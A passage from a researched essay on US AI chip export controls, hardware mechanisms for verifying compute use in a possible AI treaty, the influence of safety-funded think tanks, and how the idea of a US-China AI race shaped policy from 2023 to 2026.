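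Horizon has moved closer to China policy since its first class. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the Commerce Department and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party among the fellowship's past hosts. A fellow at either could affect export controls. Most people at both already favoured a tough policy, so a fellow might improve the design of the controls without making Washington more hawkish.

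### After the articles

Congress took up Politico's complaints within weeks. In December 2023, the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Biden had ordered to work on safety tests, to raise concerns about the agency's use of outside research. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND.

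In September 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent a letter demanding that RAND explain its part in the AI order and name any staff paid by another organisation. Cruz presented the order as a plan to censor Americans, and wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies. He didn't ask about export controls or China, although Matheny had claimed influence over both the AI order and export controls at the same meeting.

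The scrutiny doesn't seem to have made the donors retreat. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $5 million and $2.5 million in 2024, though the foundation became more careful about its image. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that the Politico series bothered the foundation, and presents its later decisions to hire experienced political communications staff and change its name as reactions to growing tensions over AI.

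The fellowships' funders also became harder to identify. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, in its own name. For 2024, the largest grants to Horizon listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without being named in the recipient's public records. Horizon may well have found new supporters, as it had said it would, but these filings can't show whether it did.

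## 2023–2024: export-control tools as groundwork for compute governance

In April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published 12 tentative ideas for American policies that he thought would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. In 2020 he had written that the foundation often couldn't tell whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm. Now he was willing to name some, though he presented them as his own opinions and warned that any of them might do more harm than good.

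Muehlhauser wanted the government to require security features in the most advanced chips, track where those chips went, and license anyone who assembled large numbers of them. He suggested tracking chips above a threshold such as the one in the October 2022 export controls. BIS had written that threshold to keep chips out of China, but it would then also determine which chips officials tracked inside the United States. Muehlhauser's list also included export controls on the most capable AI models, whoever the buyer was.

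None of Muehlhauser's 12 ideas was specifically about China, and many would bind American developers. They included licences to develop the most advanced models, independent safety tests, and a way to cut power quickly to a large cluster. He thought such rules could fail without chip tracking, because a developer with undeclared chips could avoid them.

CSET's early chip papers had contained little about AI safety. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at other safety-funded institutes, including CNAS and IAPS, were more explicit about it. They argued that officials needed better tools to catch chip smugglers, and that governments could later use the same tools to enforce safety rules or a treaty. If they were right, the export controls could have helped safety even if they hardly slowed China.

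### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest account of the theory in February 2024. They argued that chips are easier to govern than code or data because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

The paper argues that large clusters are detectable, citing an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because two people can't use the same processing power at once and whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. Information is harder to control, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

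Compute is also easier to measure than talent. Its supply is concentrated too, with Nvidia holding more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues also explained why regulators should pay attention to training, not just to the use of finished models. A finished model can run on relatively few chips, and thieves can copy it, so regulators have a better chance of finding a dangerous model while its developer is still training it.

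The paper acknowledged that this advantage could shrink. Better chips and algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Most large data centres also do ordinary computing, so finding one doesn't show that anyone is training AI there.

On that last problem, export enforcement and AI safety begin to require different information. An export official needs to know who holds a chip and where it is. A safety regulator or treaty inspector also needs to know what the chip is computing, even when its owner has broken no export rule. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that it was not possible to know even a chip's location or owner after export.

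### A chip register with inspections

A register would record who owns each advanced chip and where they keep it. It could work in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identifier that is hard to alter.
2. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer.
3. Inspectors visit data centres and compare a random sample of chips with the records.
4. If a chip is missing, its last recorded owner has to explain where it went.

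Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of a large buyer's chips have disappeared, a sample of 300 from the list has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the buyer has 20,000 chips or 200,000.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a cheaper alternative to some visits. Officials would pick chips at random from the register, and the owner would have a day or two to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had moved the chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already remove chips that fail. In one group of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

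Much of this would be useful for a treaty, which also needs a reliable inventory of chips. But an American export register would mainly list chips sold abroad. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a treaty register would have to include their chips as well.

It would also have to include chips sold before the register existed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how hard that would be. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large sites.

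Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI came to need less compute, the first part of a treaty to fail would be finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. This is a good argument for starting a chip register early, even if only for export control, because every year without one adds to the chips that treaty inspectors would later have to find.

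### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, so the owner of a chip may not be the one using it. The executive order of October 2023 called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks check who is behind an account, and to report when those customers trained large models.

A provider would first collect the customer's legal name, owners, directors and intended use of the chips. It would then compare these with government lists of restricted companies and look for signs of a front company, such as a small firm with no obvious need for so much compute. After that, it could use its billing records to estimate how much work the customer had done:

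Total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of use

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but averages 40% of that speed. Together they would do about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold above which the October 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run.

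The identity check is the part that helps with export enforcement. It has mostly been the job of chip sellers, because American export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access in July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A safety regulator would care more about the customer's total computing use, but that figure doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, ran many small ones or simulated the climate.

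Customers could also divide their work among several providers, so the providers would need to share information. A company that owns its chips has no outside provider to check on it, which is a serious gap for safety because some of the largest AI developers run their own data centres.

### Location verification

A register records where a chip should be, and location verification tests whether it is really there. The most promising method times how long a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explained in 2024 how this could work:

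1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.
5. Other landmarks repeat the test to narrow down the area.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or about 5 milliseconds each way, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. A 40-millisecond round trip would put it within about 4,000 km.

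These figures are upper limits, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS described a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. If the reply took the same route, the round trip would take at least 110 milliseconds, and the New York server could conclude only that the sender was within 11,050 km. The landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to where the chips should be.

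Even a rough estimate of a chip's location can help catch smuggling. Suppose a company claims to keep its chips in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from one of them in 4 milliseconds. That chip must be within 400 km, so it can't be in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the possible area includes southern China. That gives officials a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

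A chip's owner can easily delay its reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away, and officials can treat a long delay as suspicious. Making a chip look closer than it is would be more worrying. An owner might do this by using an unusually direct private connection or by extracting the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

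The system would be cheap compared with the chips. IAPS estimated that a simple, software-only version would cost under $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a full network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

IAPS thought the simple version would deter most smugglers. It thought verifying a treaty would require much stronger security, because a government might spend heavily on cheating and not mind if others found out. Location checks also don't work on a chip that is disconnected or switched off. Above all, they don't show what a chip is doing, so a chip in Texas could pass every check while being used to train a dangerous model.

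### Offline licensing and limits on clusters

Offline licensing would let a chip do a fixed amount of work before it needed new permission. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a design that came out of research from 2024:

1. A licensing body writes a digital licence for a particular chip, states how much work it allows, and signs it.
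2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence carries the chip's own identification number. It also checks that the licence is newer than the last one it accepted, so nobody can use an old licence twice.
3. A meter in the chip counts the work, for example by counting the clock cycles that set the chip's pace.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

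Licensing chips has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors. For export enforcement, it would have a big advantage over the other tools, because a smuggled chip would eventually stop being useful even if officials never found it.

A safety regulator could use the same system to withhold licences from a developer that skipped its safety tests. A treaty organisation could use it to limit how much compute each country used. But the meter counts operations without showing their purpose, so somebody would still have to find out what the developer was training. The licensing body would also have the power to shut down another country's AI industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as more a political objection than a technical one, and predicts that many countries will find that power unacceptable.

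Another idea is to limit how many chips can work together. Each chip would exchange data quickly with a fixed group of others but only slowly with the rest. A customer could use the chips for smaller jobs but would have trouble training a leading model. This limit could become less effective, because developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents.

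At least one part of the government was considering how to control the use of chips, as well as where they went. When BIS revised the chip rules in October 2023, it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). BIS said it might exempt such chips from some controls.

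CNAS hoped that these features would let Washington replace broad bans with narrower ones. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that regulators who can tell what people are doing with chips have less reason to keep those chips out of a country altogether. They admit that governments would need to be extremely confident in the technology before relaxing existing controls. Still, on this view, the same hardware could make export controls less necessary and possibly less damaging to relations with China.

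### Reports on training workloads

Safety rules depend most on knowing what a developer is training. Most simply, a chip could produce a signed record of how much work it had done. Software could also analyse a cluster's power use and network traffic to detect AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators were cooperating, however, and nobody had systematically tested the software against operators who disguised their work.

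A treaty would probably need more detail than that. In one proposal, the chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model during training and record a "hash" of it, a short code that changes if the snapshot changes. The developer would later tell inspectors which code and data it had used. The inspectors would choose part of the training run, repeat it on computers both sides trusted, and check that the result matched the recorded hash. A developer that had secretly trained something else would have trouble producing a matching record.

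An official looking for smuggled chips has little use for the mechanisms that safety rules need most, so export enforcement gives governments the least reason to develop them. This weakens the claim that export enforcement prepares the way for safety rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys 20 mechanisms and concludes that those most important for a treaty are also the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop features for measuring compute on the chip. Chips with those features would then take another four years to become widespread. If the companies had started when BIS asked for ideas in October 2023, the chips would have become widespread between 2029 and 2031.

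Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements gives a rough idea of which tools treaty designers want:

| Tool | What an export official could do with it | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | Trace a missing chip to its last owner | 7 of 8 |
| On-site inspectors | Check that chips are where the owner says | 7 of 8 |
| Reports on compute use | Notice a customer whose use doesn't fit its business | 5 of 8 |
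| Cryptographic proof of training | Very little | 4 of 8 |
| Offline licensing | Make smuggled chips stop working | 3 of 8 |
| Repeating declared training runs | Very little | 3 of 8 |
| Customer checks by compute providers | Find front companies | 2 of 8 |

Registers and inspections, which help enforce export controls, are also the tools that the treaty proposals most often include, though the proposals aren't fully independent because two of them share an author. Export controls therefore seem to be better preparation for counting chips than for finding out what the chips are used for.

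### Why China might not trust these tools

The export versions of these tools put American officials and companies in charge. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, BIS keeps the register, American embassies receive the returned chips, and companies such as Nvidia run the landmark servers. China and the United States would be equally unlikely to accept a treaty that put the other in charge.

Each country would need assurance that the reports it received from the other side were genuine, and that the equipment in its own data centres couldn't be used to steal secrets or shut the centres down. CNAS cited the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that was supposed to improve security but had a built-in "back door" that let officials read private data. In 2025 the Chinese government publicly raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's chips.

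There are good technical reasons for such distrust. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies' hardware. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side might also distrust the companies that designed and made the other's chips. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

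### Open designs, mutual inspection and simpler checks

One reply is to use a device that both sides can examine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate processor to an AI chip and putting both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check claims about how the owner had used the chip. Its design would be completely open, so Chinese and American engineers could both search it for back doors. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a version that would work even if the inspectors didn't trust the AI chip's internals.

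An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could evaluate the design and then compare it with a few randomly chosen finished chips. This would help, but it may not be enough against a government skilled enough to hide a change. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique for checking chips gives sufficient assurance against such an opponent.

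Baker and colleagues therefore rely heavily on equipment outside the chip. Devices that both countries had examined could monitor network traffic and power use, and operators could add some of them to existing data centres without replacing the chips. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies, none of which requires a trusted chip. They don't claim that the technical methods are ready, and expect that countries could get around them unless the methods undergo much more research and testing.

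The most direct answer to the problem of trust comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their system would watch the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

1. Devices on the cables record a hash of all the data going in and out.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, so they can't read the data.
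3. A simple optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, which lets the operator confirm that no secrets are leaving.
4. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility for checking.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side controls. The inspectors also don't have to check every record. If the operator has misreported one in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one.

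Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but their paper describes only a design. The system would rely on other inspectors to make sure that no hidden cables or transmitters bypass it. It also can't be used to find a secret data centre or to determine which kinds of training a treaty should allow.

Baker and colleagues also suggest a way to make offline licensing less threatening. Each country could issue licences for its own chips while the other monitored the computers that issued them. The monitoring country would know how many licences had been issued but couldn't refuse any. Neither country could then disable the other's chips by withholding licences, but licensing would lose much of its appeal for export enforcement.

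If none of these methods were good enough, countries could switch chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this whenever inspectors couldn't verify that a country was using its chips only for permitted work, and inspectors would then confirm that the chips stayed off. Countries could agree that a data centre has no power much more easily than they could agree on what its chips are computing. But leaving chips idle would be very expensive, so governments would probably accept this only if they were already badly frightened.

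These replies show that China's distrust of American export tools doesn't rule out a verified treaty, but that much of the technology would have to be different. A treaty could use the same methods for registering chips and sampling them at random, but it couldn't leave the records, servers and licences under American control.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement is still a useful place to test these methods. That seems right, because smugglers have strong reasons to cheat and would expose weaknesses that a friendly trial might miss. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis helped bring about fairly quick cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. If a frightening AI incident had the same effect, governments would be better off with methods that had already been tried.

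The value of this preparation also depends on who makes the chips. A security feature in Nvidia's products doesn't monitor chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. If export controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, a future treaty would require access to factories in China as well as Taiwan, and the Chinese government would have to agree to open the ones in China.

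## 2024: the race to advanced AI becomes a political argument

By 2024, people in Washington and Silicon Valley often argued that the United States had to build advanced AI before China did, but they disagreed about what policies this required. Some who feared losing control of AI wanted a long American lead so that developers would have time to be careful. Technology investors used the fear of falling behind to oppose safety rules, and in November a congressional commission asked for a national programme to race to AGI.

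Critics think safety-funded research on China helped create this argument. If it did, the donors could have known the risk, because Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could lead developers to cut corners.

### Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read set of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI, and thought the survival of the free world was at stake. Transformer reports that he called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China.

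Part of his argument was about safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this part and criticise it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Once AI can do AI research, it may improve extremely fast, in an "intelligence explosion".
2. Developers will need extra time for alignment work while this is happening.
3. A country that is well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead to do that work.
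4. From this strong position, it can also oversee the creation of an international safety regime.

The third step is also the main safety argument for the chip controls, and it has the same weakness. The leading American company can't use a lead over China to take more time on safety if another American company is close behind.

Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States could reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without China starting a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting the safety regime, or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but they think an American monopoly on it might help a dictator in the United States.

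Finally, he assumed that Washington would want a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global dominance in AI but shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. This objection applies equally to the chip controls, since they too could give a lead to a government that doesn't want to use it for safety.

Shortly after publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. By 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in the build-out he recommended, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

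### Amodei's entente and the RAND draft

In October 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to important chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a much stronger military equipped with AI.

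CSET's chip papers had dealt only with holding rivals back. Amodei combined this with moving faster at home, which leaves less time for safety research. In terms of the 2013 race model, the offer of benefits should lower enmity and the military threat should raise it, so the direction of the overall effect is unclear.

Amodei credited the strategy to a RAND draft, according to Transformer. RAND had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy's donors in 2023, which makes the draft the most direct link between a safety-funded institution and the argument for racing. Transformer doesn't report who paid for the draft. Amodei also ran a company that was already developing AI quickly, so he had his own reasons to favor the strategy.

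### China and the California safety bill

Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 made the clearest use of the argument. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer calls it the first such proposal in the United States. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

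Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly because a country could use the extra time to work on safety, whereas Andreessen treated the lead as a reason to have no safety rules.

This argument is stronger when people think the lead over China is short. A one-month delay for testing uses up a twelfth of the lead if China is a year behind, but a third if China is three months behind. Anyone who wants fewer rules therefore has an incentive to describe China as very close.

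Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it judged models by their cost and training compute rather than by the risks of how people used them. The campaign's warning about China may have helped turn opinion against the bill, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' other complaints.

Safety groups supported the bill. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group that has also promoted location verification for chips. So some people who wanted to keep chips from China also wanted American companies to test their models.

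### The call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations between the two countries. In its November 2024 report, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

This was the commission's top recommendation. The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked it the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), calling the evidence for it "threadbare". One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the military.

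A national project could have helped safety by merging competing American teams, as the 2013 model suggested. But the commission's wording emphasised racing, and a government that believed it was in a race would have found it hard to stop after a failed safety test.

### How people used the argument in 2025 and 2026

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day before. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the decision, saying the order had hampered American companies with no regard for whether China would hamper its own.

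Politicians in both parties talked this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said much the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The paper argues that arms-race thinking has led Congress to give up domestic rules.

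Two months later, at an event described in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), Trump declared that America would win the race. That month, his administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. In September, Cruz argued that beating China had to come before regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

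Companies found many other uses for the argument. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about the race, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal would get it done.

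By 2025, people were also using the race to support opposite policies on selling chips to China. Amodei told Axios' audience that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". David Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to make its own. He saw winning as getting the world to use American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. If it isn't, there is less reason to deny China chips for a few years.

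A few politicians worried about both China and AI safety. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said there that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". This was one of the most hawkish committees in Congress, so talk of a race doesn't always prevent discussion of safety.

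The more common pattern continued into 2026. When Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists that spring to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of associating with Chinese officials. In August, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. Rendall and colleagues also quote a message from Trump, sent at a time when he was playing down calls for a slowdown: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

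### The study of where the story came from

The main study of the argument's origins is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer, based on the study, compares what companies said in testimony, advertisements and lobbying with the contracts, appointments and policies of the same years, and quotes several specialists on China.

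This method is good for finding out who used the story and what they stood to gain. Palantir and Scale AI, for example, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022. But the method can't show what officials would have done if nobody had talked about a race, and many of them had their own reasons to worry about China.

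In the article, Liu blames companies most, then Eric Schmidt and the bodies he led. Liu describes the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, as full of industry insiders, and notes that it recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Liu also includes Schmidt's later think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, in a group that seems to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

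The article groups CSET with RAND based on their funding, the careers of people such as Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, and Amodei's credit to RAND. These links are decent evidence that the two institutions influenced the chip controls, but weaker evidence that they spread the idea of a race to AGI, and the article doesn't quote any CSET or RAND report that urges a race. It also wrongly says that the October 2022 rules covered model weights, which the United States didn't control until January 2025.

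The funding could have biased the article in favour of CSET and RAND. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu and Hashim name both institutions and disclose the connection, but someone without these ties might have looked harder at what the two institutions published.

Schmidt and Wang also did more than promote racing. In 2025, the same year Wang paid for the advertisement about winning the AI war, he, Schmidt and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that officials who feared falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. They compared this to the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red".

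Other researchers divide the blame differently. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that governments and policy commentators did the most to present AI as a matter of national security, which would leave think tanks with a larger share of the blame. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, fits Liu's account better because it finds that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries.

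### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He concluded that Americans and people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

The evidence comes mainly from China's plans and spending. China's 2017 plan, which first alarmed Washington, aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), that plan still comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. But China's more recent AI+ Initiative concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In its March 2026 five-year plan, China says only that it will explore paths to general AI.

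Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's compute into one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that wants to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that training ever larger language models will lead to AGI and think AI will have to learn by acting in the physical world.

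People who believe the race is real can point to other evidence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites the Bank of China's announcement of a one-trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A government could also be competing without publishing its goal. And if AI well short of AGI gives a country military or economic power, the United States and China could be in a serious race even if China never aims for superintelligence.

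The controls make the spending figures hard to interpret. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips and too little money to bet everything on larger models. A defender of the controls could therefore argue that they are why China isn't racing to AGI. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the AI+ plan reflects a view of the technology that the Communist Party held about six years earlier, before the chip ban. If he is right, the controls didn't cause China's interest in practical uses, though they may have strengthened it.

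On this evidence, economic and military competition is real, but the idea that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence is mostly an American assumption. The assumption could still do harm. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to race if the idea becomes widely accepted, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's response as an escalating cycle that could extend to Taiwan.

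Liu and Widder (2026) explain in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* how this can happen without anyone lying. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model called R1 in January 2025. They argue that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race.

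Their main example is the H800, a chip that Nvidia adapted for China and DeepSeek used to train its model. A House committee treated DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls had gaps, and so as a reason to tighten them. China's state news agency, Xinhua, treated it as proof that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate. Each government could see the other's reaction as further evidence of hostility.

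Critics of safety-funded research can argue that CSET's researchers, even if they wrote carefully, strengthened the idea of an AI race, because the export controls they helped to create became part of the evidence for it. This is a better argument than the claim that CSET invented the race.

There is also some evidence that race talk has hurt people in China who want safety rules. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the AI Action Plan came out, which began by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but earlier critics of race talk usually lacked such examples.

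### The quarrel among effective altruists

The commission's call for a Manhattan Project started an argument among effective altruists online. One participant thought the commission couldn't have been listening to the movement, since most effective altruists who worked on AI safety opposed arms races. Another replied that the movement was partly responsible. This critic argued that the export controls had been meant mainly to beat China in developing AI, and so saw them as a central example of hawkishness towards China and a natural forerunner of the commission's proposal.

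By contrast, a defender of CSET recalled that its early researchers were known for opposing escalation, and that they challenged exaggerated claims about Chinese AI because they thought false fears made an arms race more likely. The defender accepted that the export controls were harder to classify, but noted that they set China back without necessarily bringing the United States closer to AGI, so a person could support them and still oppose a Manhattan Project.

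CSET's publications confirm both the critic's claim that the chip papers aimed to preserve an advantage over China and the defender's claim that CSET also did work to calm fears of China.

Much of the rest was hearsay. The critic had heard that several leaders in Open Philanthropy's policy circle agreed with Aschenbrenner about China, but thought this was only about 50% likely to be true. Another participant remembered that just before ChatGPT was released, the mainstream view among effective altruists was that China had to be beaten, but someone else remembered the opposite.

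The critic also suggested why policy staff might be more hawkish than other effective altruists. People in Washington are at a disadvantage if they say both that AI will be extremely powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China, so those who work there may gradually stop saying it. Karnofsky had described similar pressures in 2021. If this is right, donors could have strengthened the race argument by paying people to be persuasive in Washington, without asking for hawkish research.

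The underlying disagreement was about how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing cuts the chance of China getting there first from 30% to 10% but raises the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI from 5% to 15%. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should support racing, because the total danger falls from 35% to 25%. But if they think a Chinese victory is only a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, they should not, because racing then removes the equivalent of two percentage points of catastrophe risk and adds ten. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the controls and still disagree about whether to support a race.

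Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy later took a more favourable view of the controls, saying they were "arguably" among the most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks. His other examples included the network of government AI safety institutes and companies' own safety policies. He was arguing that quiet work over many years had achieved more than public campaigns. He didn't explain how the controls had reduced the risk, which would be useful to know given his earlier doubts about judging such policies.

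### Would industry have said it anyway?

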